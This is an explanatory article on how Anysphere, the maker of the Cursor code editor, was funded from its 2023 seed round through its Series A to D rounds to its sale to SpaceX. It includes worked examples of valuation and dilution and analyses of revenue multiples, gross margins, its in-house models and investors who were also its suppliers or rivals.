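# How Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, was funded, from its 2023 seed round to its sale to SpaceX

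## Anysphere and its first $11 million, 2022 to 2023

Anysphere is the American software company behind Cursor, a code editor in which AI models write, change and explain programs alongside the user. Four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded it: Michael Truell, the chief executive; Sualeh Asif, the chief product officer; Aman Sanger; and Arvid Lunnemark, who left in October 2025. Investors bought shares at five successive prices between 2023 and 2025, the last of which valued the company at $29.3 billion. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, completed its purchase of Anysphere on 14 August 2026, paying $60 billion in its own stock, and renamed the Cursor app Grok Build that November.

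Cursor first came out in March 2023. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, traces the design to the founders' impatience with GitHub Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft's code-hosting subsidiary had opened to all developers in June 2022. Copilot was a plug-in, so it could do only what the editor it ran in allowed. Anysphere instead built its own version (a fork) of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's free, open source and widely used editor. Users kept a familiar screen and their old settings, and the company could change any of the underlying code. The AI models came from outside, at first from OpenAI. Anysphere therefore depended on OpenAI before it had much revenue, and the OpenAI Startup Fund later led its seed round.

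### How a priced round works

In a funding round, a company issues new shares and sells them to investors. The lead investor, usually the one putting in the most money, negotiates the price and terms, and the others generally accept them. That price multiplied by all the shares in existence after the round gives the post-money valuation. Subtract the new money and the result is the pre-money valuation. It follows that:

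share of the company sold = money raised ÷ post-money valuation

If the founders of an invented company hold all 8 million of its shares and an investor buys 2 million new ones at $1 each, the company then has 10 million shares and a post-money valuation of $10 million. The investor owns $2 million ÷ $10 million, or 20%. The founders still have 8 million shares, but their ownership has fallen from 100% to 80%, which is called dilution. If the company later sells another 10% of itself for $10 million, at a post-money valuation of $100 million, each existing shareholder's percentage falls by a tenth, so the founders drop to 72% and the first investor to 18%. The first investor's stake, which cost $2 million, is now worth $18 million on paper.

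This company is worth $100 million only on paper, because nobody has paid that much for all of it. One investor has paid $10 million for a tenth, and probably for a better class of share than the founders own. Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which carries rights such as being repaid before common shareholders in a sale. If the invented company had sold itself for $5 million soon after its first round, an investor with the ordinary version of that right would have got back its full $2 million, rather than the $1 million that 20% of the price would have brought. In a $50 million sale, the same investor would do better to give up the right and take 20%, or $10 million.

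Two more measures, annualized revenue and the revenue multiple, recur in the history of Anysphere's prices. Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a company that took in $100,000 last month has annualized revenue of $1.2 million, even if it takes in less in the months that follow. The revenue multiple is the company's valuation divided by its annualized revenue, so the same company would have a multiple of 10 at a valuation of $12 million.

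### The first investors

Ali Partovi, an early backer of Facebook and Airbnb, runs Neo, a firm that picks about 30 students a year for mentoring and hopes to invest in what they build later. Partovi met Truell in June 2019, when Truell was 18 and had just finished his first year at MIT, and gave him a coding problem to solve on paper. In Neo's *The Cursor prehistory*, Partovi recalls deciding within minutes to back anything Truell might start. Sanger joined the same program. In their last year at MIT, Truell and Sanger, along with another student, Ben Spector, told Partovi that they wanted to found an AI company.

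Inflation and rising interest rates had led venture investors to pull back by the spring of 2022, and Spector left the project to do a PhD. Truell and Sanger asked Neo to lead their first financing at a valuation that Partovi thought was high for the market. He sensed that they had no better offer, so he planned to propose about 30% less. Stephen Cornwell, a 23-year-old colleague who had sat in on the call, advised against it. Neo improved its offer, and the two sides settled on a valuation 10% below the founders' original figure.

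Partovi gives no dollar amounts, but the percentages are enough to work out how much Neo conceded. A fixed investment buys a larger share at a lower valuation. If the founders of the invented company had asked for a $10 million post-money valuation, an investor's $2 million would have bought 20% at that valuation, 22.2% at one 10% lower and 28.6% at one 30% lower. By that calculation, Neo gave up a little over a fifth of the stake it first had in mind to avoid losing the deal.

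BoxGroup, a New York venture firm, wrote Truell a check for $750,000 in June 2022, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *How David Tisch’s BoxGroup turned a $750K bet on Cursor*. Claire Smilow, then a principal at the firm, had interviewed Truell in 2019 for a student-run venture fund and pressed her colleagues to back him before anyone else did. Partovi also describes Neo's investment as the first. Most likely both firms invested in the same financing at the price Neo had negotiated, though neither has described it that way. Partovi places Neo's offer in about the same month, Truell and Sanger had asked Neo to lead, and BoxGroup regularly invests alongside other firms.

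Cursor did not exist when the two firms invested. Truell's idea at the time was AI for computer-aided design, the software engineers use to draw machine parts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO is a former Google intern* that Truell later called it a "copilot for mechanical engineers". He had liked the field partly because it was "sleepy and uncompetitive". Two of his eventual cofounders were working on encrypted messaging. After about six months, the team turned to coding tools, which it had avoided because the competition looked too strong.

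So the company's first valuation had nothing to do with the product that later made it valuable. David Tisch, BoxGroup's founder, told Garfinkle that the decision "was always about the people", and Partovi says much the same. Both were speaking after a $60 billion sale, which may have led them to remember being surer than they were. The size of BoxGroup's 2022 check is better evidence of its confidence. It was about 0.6% of a $127.5 million fund that made more than 100 investments. A firm makes bets of that size when it expects most of them to return little and can't tell which will do well.

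### Where the first $3 million came from

Anysphere announced its $8 million seed round in October 2023, in *We Raised $8M from OpenAI*, and put its total funding at $11 million. The other $3 million, raised earlier, is poorly documented in public sources. Contrary Research lists a single pre-seed round, of $400,000, in April 2022. BoxGroup's check cannot be part of that round because it was nearly twice as large and came two months later.

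Some of the confusion probably arose because there were originally two companies. Partovi writes that Truell and Sanger "merged with Anysphere" after Neo invested, joining their college friends Asif and Lunnemark, so the name Anysphere first belonged to Asif and Lunnemark's company. *OpenAI's Investment Map has been Revealed*, a survey of OpenAI's portfolio by the Chinese venture firm ZhenFund, named only Sanger and Truell as Cursor's founders, which is consistent with Partovi's account. The $400,000 may be what Asif and Lunnemark had raised for their own project before the merger. Contrary Research says instead that all four founders raised it to start building a code editor, but by Truell's chronology none of them was building one in April 2022. If Contrary Research has the purpose wrong, its other details may be unreliable too.

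A third piece of the $3 million may have come from Converge, OpenAI's accelerator, a short program that trains young companies and invests in them. Contrary Research records that Anysphere graduated from it in 2023, which fits the program's dates of 5 December 2022 to 27 January 2023, given in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft invest $100 million in transformative AI startups*. Each company received $1 million for equity, early access to OpenAI's models, and five weeks of workshops and office hours with OpenAI staff, according to Tech Brew's *OpenAI is also a startup investor. Here's its investment thesis* (2022). The early access was useful to a team about to release a product built on those models. Cursor came out in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4.

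| Money before the seed round | Date | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed round, investors unnamed | April 2022 | $400,000 | Contrary Research |
| BoxGroup | June 2022 | $750,000 | Garfinkle |
| Neo | about June 2022 | undisclosed | Neo |
| OpenAI's accelerator | winter of 2022–23 | $1 million, on the standard terms | Tech Brew |

The three known amounts add up to $2.15 million. If all of them belong in the $3 million, $850,000 remains for Neo and anyone else who took part, which is a plausible size for a first check. This estimate could be wrong, because Anysphere may have counted the accelerator's $1 million inside the $8 million "from OpenAI", and its total may leave out whatever Asif and Lunnemark raised separately. The size of Neo's check, the valuation it settled on and the way the two pairs of founders divided the merged company's shares are all unpublished, so outsiders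 can't calculate what percentage of Anysphere the earliest investors held when the seed round diluted them.

### The October 2023 seed round

The OpenAI Startup Fund led the seed round. Nat Friedman, who was chief executive of GitHub when it previewed Copilot in 2021, and Arash Ferdowsi, a cofounder of the file-storage company Dropbox, also invested their own money as angels. McKay, in *Anysphere Raises $8M to Build Cursor, an AI-Powered IDE*, mentions other angels without naming them. A later report, relayed in Benzinga's *OpenAI-Backed Startup Anysphere Raises $400M In New Funding Round*, adds two venture firms, BoxGroup and Sequoia Capital, and dates the round to July 2023, three months before the announcement. That gap is unremarkable, since startups often announce a round months after closing it. But the report is second-hand and Benzinga's headline wrongly gives a valuation as the amount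 raised, so the Sequoia detail in particular needs better support.

In its own headline, Anysphere described the $8 million as coming "from OpenAI", which was imprecise in two ways. The $8 million was the whole round, including money from angels, and the OpenAI Startup Fund's share is not public. The fund's money came from outside partners, including Microsoft, and OpenAI itself was not an investor, as NDTV's *OpenAI Removes Sam Altman's Ownership Of Its Startup Fund* explains. Those partners had committed $175 million by May 2023.

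Axios reported in *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) that, according to securities filings, the fund's legal owner was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and not OpenAI itself. A spokesperson told Axios that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to get started and was always meant to be temporary. The arrangement was still in force when Anysphere took the money. Its weakness became clear in November 2023, weeks after the seed announcement, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He was reinstated within days, but it is unclear whether he would have kept the fund if he had not returned. A March 2024 filing transferred control to Ian Hathaway, who had helped manage the fund since 2021. OpenAI maintains that Altman never had a financial interest in it.

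Accounts differ on who chose Anysphere. NDTV reports that Altman made the fund's investment decisions. OpenAI credits Hathaway with running the accelerator and the investment in Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. Both accounts could be true if one person found the companies and the other approved them.

The fund offered Anysphere more than cash. When Altman announced it in May 2021, he promised the companies it backed early access to future OpenAI systems, discounts on Azure (Microsoft's cloud computing service) and help from OpenAI's staff, as AIwire (2021) reported. Although OpenAI had no money in the fund, these perks made it resemble a strategic investor, one that also does business with the companies it backs. The Information wrote that the strategy could tie a generation of startups to OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud.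 Anysphere's position was especially odd because Microsoft, one of the fund's backers, owned both the editor that Cursor copied and, through GitHub, the assistant that Cursor was trying to displace. OpenAI later became a direct rival as well.

Anysphere's announcement was mostly a recruiting notice. The company wanted a small team of engineers and researchers to build an editor in which it would be impossible to write bugs, and in which 50 lines of rough pseudocode would turn into a 2,000-line change to a program. It hoped that within a few years Cursor might be producing "most of the world's software", but admitted in the same post that it was a long way from that. According to McKay, the nearer-term goals for the money were to make Cursor better at editing several files at once, understanding a customer's whole codebase and learning unfamiliar programming libraries.

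McKay puts Anysphere's annual recurring revenue at $1 million, or about $83,000 a month, from individual developers and small teams some seven months after launch. The company did not disclose its valuation, so the actual revenue multiple is unknown, but the formula for a priced round gives a rough range. If $8 million bought 20% of Anysphere, the post-money valuation was $40 million, or 40 times annualized revenue; if it bought 10%, the valuation was $80 million, or 80 times revenue. With sales that small, a few hundred new subscribers could noticeably change the multiple within a month, so the seed investors are unlikely to have based their price on it.

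## From $400 million to $29.3 billion in four rounds, 2024 to 2025

In April 2024, six months after the seed announcement, Anysphere's annualized revenue was about $4 million. By November 2025 it was above $1 billion, and the company had sold shares four more times. The share prices below come from *Anysphere (Cursor AI) IPO*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for private companies' shares. Forge bases its prices on the certificates of incorporation, or charters, that companies file.

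| | Series A | Series B | Series C | Series D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price agreed or reported | about June 2024 | 19 December 2024 | early May 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
| Announced | 22 August 2024 | 16 January 2025 | 5 June 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
| Amount | $60 million | $105 million | $900 million | $2.3 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $400 million | $2.6 billion | $9.9 billion | $29.3 billion |
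| Price per share | $12.51 | $69.92 | $233.97 | $630.13 |
| Lead investors | Andreessen Horowitz, probably with Thrive Capital | Thrive Capital | Thrive Capital | Accel, Coatue |
| Other investors | OpenAI, Jeff Dean, Noam Brown, Patrick Collison | Andreessen Horowitz, Benchmark | Andreessen Horowitz, Accel, DST Global | Thrive Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, DST Global, Nvidia, Google |
| Share of company sold | 15% | 4% | 9% | 8% |
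| Annualized revenue at announcement | about $19 million (estimate) | $100 million | over $500 million | over $1 billion |
| Revenue multiple at announcement | 21 | 26 | 20 | 29 |

### Series A: a bet on the interface

The Series A valuation was about seven times the $59.1 million that Forge derives for the seed round. In Cursor's *Series A and Magic*, the company reported more than 40,000 customers and listed its new backers. They included two large venture firms, Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive Capital, and OpenAI, whose startup fund had led the seed round. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, invested their own money, as did founders of GitHub, Ramp, Perplexity, OpenAI and Stripe (Patrick Collison, according to Forge).

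The company didn't name a lead investor. All Global News' *Cursor AI Raises $100M at $2.6B Valuation* lists Andreessen Horowitz as the lead and Thrive as a participant. Best of AI's *In just 4 months AI coding assistant Cursor raised another $100M* (2024), a summary of a TechCrunch story, reports that Andreessen Horowitz "did not co-lead this time" in Series B, which suggests that it and Thrive had shared the lead in Series A.

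Andreessen Horowitz published its reasons for investing on the day of the announcement. In *Investing in Cursor*, Bornstein, Mascorro and colleagues (2024) noted that the major AI models could already do basic programming tasks with better than 90% accuracy. But developers spend most of their time maintaining, debugging and adjusting existing programs, which requires understanding what the code is for. The firm's partners thought engineers could shift that creative work around but never automate it completely. They therefore thought the problem worth solving was how to make a model work well alongside a person, and they expected the interface between the two to become one of the most important tools a developer uses.

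They also thought the interface would be hard to build, because it had to let users edit several files at once and let a model insert code into the middle of a file, even though the model was an outside system that might answer the same request differently each time. As evidence that Anysphere had succeeded, they cited its users at OpenAI, Shopify and Instacart, how rarely users went back to other editors, and their own team's enthusiasm. They gave no figures for revenue or for how many customers stayed.

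This argument holds only while AI models are good enough to be useful but not good enough to work unsupervised, which was the case for a little over a year. Wang, Bornstein and Casado (2026), writing for the same firm in *Cursor + SpaceXAI*, acknowledge that by the end of 2025 coding agents could do whole tasks well enough to make people ask why they needed an editor at all. They add that serious developers still wanted to look at the code, but fewer people took Cursor's advantage for granted.

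Andreessen Horowitz was eager to invest. The Information reported that before the firm owned any shares, it offered the founders GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, which it rarely does for startups outside its portfolio. The offer suited Anysphere, which was already training small models to predict a programmer's next edit. The firm then held just two fundraising meetings with the founders, a formal pitch and a breakfast, before investing.

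Wang and colleagues remember Truell explaining in their office in June 2024 why large companies would buy Cursor rather than stay with Visual Studio Code. They found this "so hard to believe" but were sure of him anyway. They published this account on the day the sale to SpaceX closed, so it calls for the same caution as Partovi's and Tisch's recollections. Still, a firm that decides after two meetings has had little time to study the business and is probably relying heavily on its view of the founders.

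### Series B: how the price rose sixfold

Between April and October 2024, Anysphere's revenue grew from $4 million a year to $4 million a month. Ramirez-Camara reports in *AI coding assistant Cursor's parent company has triggered a bidding war* that the venture firms Benchmark, Index Ventures, Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive then made unsolicited offers. The first offers valued the company at $1.5 billion, nearly four times the Series A price. The firms bid against each other, and by early November the bidding had reached $2.5 billion.

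Valuation was the obvious thing for investors to compete on. Anysphere had a small team and had raised $60 million only months before, so offering more money would probably not have won it over. A higher valuation also cost the winner less than the headline figure suggests. Its $105 million bought 4% of the company at $2.6 billion, and would have bought 7% at $1.5 billion. The winner gave up those three percentage points, much as Neo had accepted a smaller stake in 2022 to avoid losing the deal. The price of the new shares also set the paper value of all the existing ones, so selling $105 million in shares added about $2.2 billion to the company's valuation.

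The bidding was less reckless than it looks because revenue was growing rapidly. The top offer was 52 times October's annualized revenue of $48 million. But at the pace of the previous six months, revenue was doubling in less than two months, and each doubling would halve the multiple if the price stayed the same. By the January announcement, revenue had passed $100 million and the multiple on the agreed price had fallen to 26.

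Thrive won the deal to lead the Series B. TechCrunch's sources named it as the sole lead when the news broke on 19 December, and McKay, in *Anysphere Raises $105M for AI Coding Assistant Cursor, Reaching $2.5B Valuation*, agrees, adding Benchmark to the investors. Index does not appear in the published lists. Plushcap's *Series B and Automating Code*, a summary of the company's own post, mentions Thrive and Andreessen Horowitz without saying who led. The Next Web (2026) credits both firms with leading, in an article about later talks at $50 billion that never became a completed round. The reports from the time of the deal are better evidence, and they name Thrive alone as the lead. Cursor's blog dates the announcement to 16 January 2025.

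The valuation has been reported as $2.4 billion, $2.5 billion and $2.6 billion. TechCrunch's *In just 4 months, AI coding assistant Cursor raised another $100M* (2024) gave $2.5 billion in the headline and a post-money valuation of $2.6 billion in the text. Both were right, because $2.5 billion was the pre-money valuation, as TechCrunch's *Cursor’s Anysphere nabs $9.9B valuation, soars past $500M ARR* made clear six months later. Adding the $105 million raised gives $2.6 billion, which is also Forge's figure. SiliconANGLE's *Anysphere reportedly raises $100M for its AI-driven Cursor code editor* (2024) gave $2.4 billion and attributed it to TechCrunch. Somebody probably mistook $2.5 billion for the post-money valuation and subtracted the new money from it.

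### Series C: $900 million, and a suitor turned away

Reports of the Series C valuation have a similar discrepancy. The Decoder's *Cursor developer Anysphere closes mega financing round* relayed a valuation of around $9 billion in May 2025, and a month later Bloomberg reported $9.9 billion. If the first figure was pre-money, the $900 million raised accounts for the whole difference. The share price doesn't seem to have changed. Nasdaq Private Market's *Cursor Stock* dates the round to 5 May, and Augment's *Cursor AI*, a listing on another share marketplace, gives the same price as Forge, $233.97 a share, and dates it to May.

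Thrive again led the round. Andreessen Horowitz returned, and Accel and DST Global, a firm known for large investments in internet companies, joined. The $900 million was about five times the total Anysphere had raised before. The company said it would spend the money on AI coding research. By then, more than half of the Fortune 500 were using Cursor, according to Plushcap's *Series C and Scale*.

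OpenAI approached Anysphere about buying it in 2024 and again in 2025, according to a CNBC report carried by Dataconomy, but the talks did not lead to a deal. OpenAI then entered talks to buy Windsurf, a competing AI code editor, for around $3 billion. Around the same time, Bloomberg reported that investors were discussing a valuation close to $10 billion with Anysphere. The price OpenAI was willing to pay for Anysphere is not public, but founders who could raise money at that valuation and stay in control had little reason to accept anything near Windsurf's price.

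### Series D: paying for its own models

Five months later Anysphere raised $2.3 billion, more than twice the Series C amount. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cursor Raises Funds at $29.3 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that Accel, which had joined in Series C, led the round with Coatue, a new investor. Thrive, Andreessen Horowitz and DST Global invested again.

Nvidia and Google invested at Anysphere's invitation. According to Outlook Business' *AI Coding Start-up Anysphere Raises $2.3 Billion, Soaring to $29.3 Billion Valuation*, people familiar with the deal said the aim was to "deepen the partnership" with them. Both were strategic investors. Nvidia makes the chips on which companies train AI models and was already a Cursor customer, while Google sells AI models and the computing power to run them.

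In the press release, Cursor (2025) said the money would pay for research, product development, more staff and "frontier model training". It gave the example of Composer, the coding model it had launched in October. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes Composer as a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. By the company's own measure, Composer ran four times faster than models of comparable quality.

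Anysphere's plans had changed since Andreessen Horowitz backed it. In August 2024, Bornstein and colleagues had praised the founders for knowing what they did not need to do, such as train a new foundation model, the large general-purpose kind that OpenAI sells. Fifteen months later, Anysphere was raising billions partly to train models. The reversal was only partial, because the company planned to take open source models and train them further on data from Cursor's users, as Jordan Topoleski, the chief operating officer, later told Wang and colleagues. Even that takes a great deal of computing power, and Topoleski said the company had long been "compute-starved".

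Enterprise revenue had also grown 100-fold since the start of 2025, according to the release. The base must have been very small, because total annualized revenue had only just passed $1 billion. Even if all of that came from enterprises, their annualized revenue in January could not have been much more than $10 million.

### What the charters reveal about the terms

Anysphere announced how much it had raised, from whom and, in the later rounds, at what valuation. Its announcements did not mention liquidation preferences, which decide who gets repaid first in a sale. Forge's charter data shows that every series of preferred stock, from seed to Series D, had an ordinary preference, limited to the original investment, and converted into common stock one for one. All the series ranked equally. They also carried an 8% non-cumulative dividend, so any dividend the company chose not to pay did not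 build up as a debt to investors.

This protection was valuable to the Series D investors. Preferences across all rounds totaled at most $3.4 billion. If Anysphere had sold for that amount soon after Series D, 88% below its valuation, the Series D investors would still have recovered their money, while employees holding common shares would have received little or nothing. The $630.13 price of a share with this protection therefore overstates what a common share was worth. The protection applies in a sale, but preferred shares usually convert to common shares if a company goes public.

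Charter data also shows that early holders gained less than the valuations imply, because the number of shares grew. From Series A to Series D, the valuation rose 73-fold but the price per share rose only 50-fold. Dividing each valuation by the share price gives about 32 million shares after Series A and 46.5 million after Series D. By Forge's count, the three later rounds account for about 8.5 million of the increase. The other 6 million probably went mostly to employees, including shares set aside for future hires, and to the owners of companies Anysphere bought, such as Supermaven, a maker of code-completion software that joined in November 2024. An investor who held 10% of the company just before Series A and bought no more shares would have had about 5.8% after Series D.

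Forge lists Series D as 3.14 million shares for $1.98 billion, whereas both Anysphere and its law firm, Goodwin (2025), put the round at $2.3 billion. Forge's share price of $630.13 matches a broker's listing, Gracia Group's *Anysphere (Cursor)*, so the price does not explain the gap. Investors may have spent the remaining $320 million buying existing shares from employees or earlier backers. In that case the money would have gone to the sellers rather than the company, and the new shares would have been 6.8% of Anysphere instead of 8%. Alternatively, Forge's count may be incomplete.

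Neither the company nor its investors disclosed whether insiders sold shares in any of these rounds or which investors received board seats. According to a news headline that Forge reproduces, creditors of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, sold an early stake for $200,000, and it was potentially worth $500 million by the time of the Series C.

### How much of the rise was growth

A rise in valuation comes from higher revenue, a higher multiple of revenue, or both. How much each contributed depends on when revenue is measured. Published multiples generally use revenue at the announcement, but investors had usually agreed on the price weeks or months earlier, when revenue was much lower.

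| | Revenue around the time of pricing | Multiple | Revenue at announcement | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | about $9 million (June 2024, estimate) | 44 | about $19 million | 21 |
| Series B | $48 million (October 2024) | 54 | $100 million | 26 |
| Series C | about $300 million (April 2025) | 33 | $500 million | 20 |
| Series D | about $1 billion | 29 | $1 billion | 29 |

The Series A figures are the weakest. *Cursor at $100M ARR*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, dates its revenue estimate of $19 million to June 2024. But if revenue grew at a constant percentage rate from $4 million in April to $48 million in October, it would have been about $9 million in June and $21 million in August. Sacra's estimate therefore fits August, when the round was announced, better than June, when it was priced. For Series C, the Financial Times reported revenue of about $200 million,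 which would put the valuation at 50 times revenue. TechCrunch had reported $300 million in mid-April, which fits better with its later report that revenue was doubling about every two months from $100 million in January.

On the announcement figures, the rise in valuation to Series B came mostly from revenue, which grew 5.3-fold, while the ratio of valuation to revenue (the multiple) rose by about a quarter. For Series C, revenue grew fivefold but the multiple fell, so the valuation rose only 3.8-fold. For Series D, revenue doubled, which at an unchanged multiple would have raised the valuation from $9.9 billion to $19.8 billion. The other $9.5 billion of the $29.3 billion valuation came from investors paying a higher multiple.

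Most of that apparent generosity disappears when revenue is measured at the time of pricing, which is fairer because it is closer to what investors knew when they made their offers. By that measure, revenue more than tripled between Series C and Series D, and the multiple of valuation to revenue fell from 33 to 29. Over all four rounds, the multiple fell by about a third, from 44 to 29, while revenue grew roughly 110-fold.

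Series D investors paid nearly the same multiple as Series C investors had, although Anysphere was growing less than half as fast. Slower growth would be expected to lower the multiple. Revenue doubled about every two months in the spring of 2025 but then took five months to go from $500 million to $1 billion. At the spring pace, it would have reached about $3 billion by mid-November.

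## Whether the business supported the prices

A revenue multiple leaves out the cost of earning the revenue. Ordinary software companies spend little to serve one more customer and keep 70 to 80 cents of each dollar of sales as gross margin. Anysphere had to pay for AI models every time someone used Cursor, and in the months around its $29.3 billion round it spent more on serving customers than they paid.

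### Where a subscription dollar went

A developer on Cursor's Pro plan paid Anysphere $20 a month. When the developer asked for a change to a program, Cursor sent the request and the relevant code to a model run by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or another supplier. The supplier charged Anysphere for the amount of text the model read and wrote. Gross margin was what remained after those bills and smaller costs such as hosting, and it had to cover salaries and research.

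If each user paid $20 a month and every request cost Anysphere 10 cents, a light user who sent 50 requests a month would cost the company $5, for a gross margin of 75%. A heavy user who sent 1,000 would cost $100, for a loss of $80. Five light users and one heavy user would together pay $120 and cost $125, for a gross margin of minus 4%. The assumed 10 cents is close to the real price. Cursor estimated that $20 bought about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, or about 9 cents each.

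Cursor's early plans limited the number of requests, which was a poor way to limit costs once an AI agent could read dozens of files to answer a single request. In mid-June 2025 Anysphere moved individual subscribers to metered pricing. A $20 subscription now included $20 of model use at the suppliers' list prices, and further use cost extra. Some users ran out after a few prompts and faced unexpected charges, according to Simplify, a jobs site that profiles employers. Truell apologized for explaining the change badly and offered refunds for unexpected usage charges between 16 June and 4 July. Team plans began moving to variable prices that September.

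With metering, the hypothetical heavy user pays $100 for $100 of requests, so Anysphere breaks even instead of losing $80. Contrary Research reports that analysts criticized Anysphere for charging customers no more than it paid for the models, and sometimes less. At those prices, Anysphere could earn a margin only from subscribers who used less than they paid for, or from discounts it negotiated with suppliers.

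### The reported margins

In August 2025, Dotan reported in *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* that Anysphere's gross margin was negative overall, though it varied from week to week. The worst losses came from some individual developers whose heavy use left Anysphere with large bills from Anthropic. Margins on business customers were far better because their contracts combined a per-seat price with a usage charge. Metering had been in force for almost two months by then without making the overall margin positive.

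Anysphere's gross margin was minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, according to a leaked figure published by The Information. That means the company spent $1.23 to serve customers for every dollar they paid. Annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion in November to $2 billion in February, so the quarter's revenue was probably between $250 million and $500 million. That implies a loss of roughly $60 million to $115 million before paying engineers. The Series D investors bought their shares early in that quarter.

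The Information reported that the overall margin had turned positive by late April, though Sacra estimates that it was only slightly positive. According to The Decoder, Forbes found that consumer subscriptions lost money while business plans were profitable. TechCrunch reported the same split that April, according to the technology site devtake.

Even these figures may make the company's finances look better than they were. The Information cites Cursor as an example of a startup that books part of its model costs as marketing, which raises the gross margin but leaves the total loss unchanged. It isn't clear how much of these costs Anysphere booked as marketing, or whether the minus 23% was calculated before or after it did so.

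### Composer and Kimi

The other way Anysphere could cut its bill was to send fewer requests to outside models. It paid Anthropic a price that included a profit for each request Cursor sent to Claude, but only paid for computing when the request went to its own model, Composer. In the invented example, suppose a Composer request costs 2 cents and half of all requests go to Composer. The bill for serving the six subscribers falls from $125 to $75, and the gross margin rises from minus 4% to about 38%, while subscribers pay the same amount.

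On 5 January 2026, Truell called an all-hands meeting that employees described as urgent and told them the company had to build its own models. He also told staff to cancel unnecessary meetings, according to Bao (鲍) in the Chinese article *AI编程新贵Cursor来时路*. In March, Anysphere released Composer 2, which it built on Kimi, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes for others to download and adapt. Starting from Kimi spared Anysphere the most expensive stage of training. Relying on Kimi was also safer than buying from Anthropic, because Moonshot could not switch off a copy that Anysphere already had.

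According to Amplifying, a research firm that tracks coding agents, Cursor says more than 85% of Composer 2.5, released in May, was its own work. A percentage of "work" has no standard meaning, and a small share of the training effort can account for much of a model's knowledge.

Sacra credits the April improvement to Composer and to sending more requests to cheaper models. The timing fits, but sales to businesses, which carried better margins, were growing too. Companies also usually book training costs as research rather than as a cost of serving customers. Switching from paying for other companies' models to training its own can therefore raise a company's gross margin well before it reduces total spending.

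### Investors who were also suppliers or rivals

OpenAI had the most complicated relationship with Anysphere. It invested in the Series A, sold models to Cursor, and competed with it through its own coding agent, Codex. Cursor was one of OpenAI's five largest customers by revenue at the start of 2026, according to Wired. CNBC and Contrary Research both report that OpenAI tried to buy Anysphere in 2024 and again in 2025, while Dotan mentions only one attempt. Contrary Research adds that Anysphere declined several acquisition offers to stay independent, but doesn't name the bidders. The evidence for two attempts by OpenAI is therefore reasonably good. Anysphere probably refused both times, but the evidence for that is weaker.

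Shareholders in private companies often receive financial information that outsiders don't, so OpenAI may have had a better view of Cursor's growth than another bidder or rival. This is supposition, because OpenAI's information rights are not public. Thrive led the Series B and Series C rounds while holding a large stake in OpenAI. It therefore stood to profit from both Cursor and Codex, and would have been on both sides of a sale to OpenAI. Any effect of this overlap on the advice Thrive gave Anysphere is conjecture.

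Google invested in Anysphere's Series D while supplying Cursor with Gemini models and selling a competing product, Gemini Code Assist. In July 2025, it had also made a $2.4 billion deal to license technology from Windsurf, another Cursor rival, and hire its leaders. Some of the money that Google and Nvidia put into Anysphere could have come back to them as payments for models or computing power. This is ordinary in strategic investment. It would be more troubling if the two companies had bought shares in return for a promise of business, but public accounts of the round describe a closer partnership and no such promise.

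The best-documented harm from a supplier came in 2025, when Anthropic cut off Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid rumors that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Contrary Research puts Windsurf's annualized revenue at $100 million that April and $82 million in July. Anthropic does not appear on Anysphere's published investor lists, and Bao reports that Cursor's executives feared similar treatment. By Cursor's account, Anthropic's executives had privately assured them before Claude Code came out that it was more a research project than a major commercial effort. OpenAI had invested early in Anysphere but still withdrew its models from Cursor after SpaceX bought the company.

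An employee told reporters that Cursor had once brought in 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. That is hard to reconcile with the size of the two companies. Cursor's annualized revenue was about $200 million in March 2025, judging by the growth rate reported then. If Cursor had paid all of that to Anthropic, and it made up 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, Anthropic's annualized revenue would have been $400 million to $500 million. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that month, at least 120 times that amount. The employee may have meant a brief earlier period, or only one part of Anthropic's business.

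### The argument over $29.3 billion

By early 2026, skeptics could point to a competitor, Anthropic, with a cost advantage. The Decoder, citing Forbes, reported that Cursor's internal analysis found a $200-a-month Claude Code subscription could use up to $2,000 of computing in 2025, and that a person who had seen similar analyses put the later figure at about $5,000. Both figures are maximums, and the first comes from a rival of Anthropic. If they are based on Anthropic's list prices, which include its profit, they also overstate what the subscriptions cost Anthropic. But Cursor had to pay something close to list prices, so matching Anthropic's offer with Anthropic's models would have led to unsustainable losses.

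Bratton reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that companies moved "en masse" to Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, and that Cursor and GitHub Copilot often lost business as a result. Claude Code reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue by February 2026, compared with about $2 billion for Cursor. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts Codex at $1 billion in January. On those figures, Cursor had about 36% of the three products' combined revenue a year after Claude Code's launch.

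Cursor was losing market share, but the market was growing fast enough that its sales still rose. Its annualized revenue went from $1 billion in November to $2.7 billion in March, doubling roughly every three months, compared with five months before Series D. Growth sped up while people on X were declaring the product dead, which is strong evidence that customers were not simply leaving.

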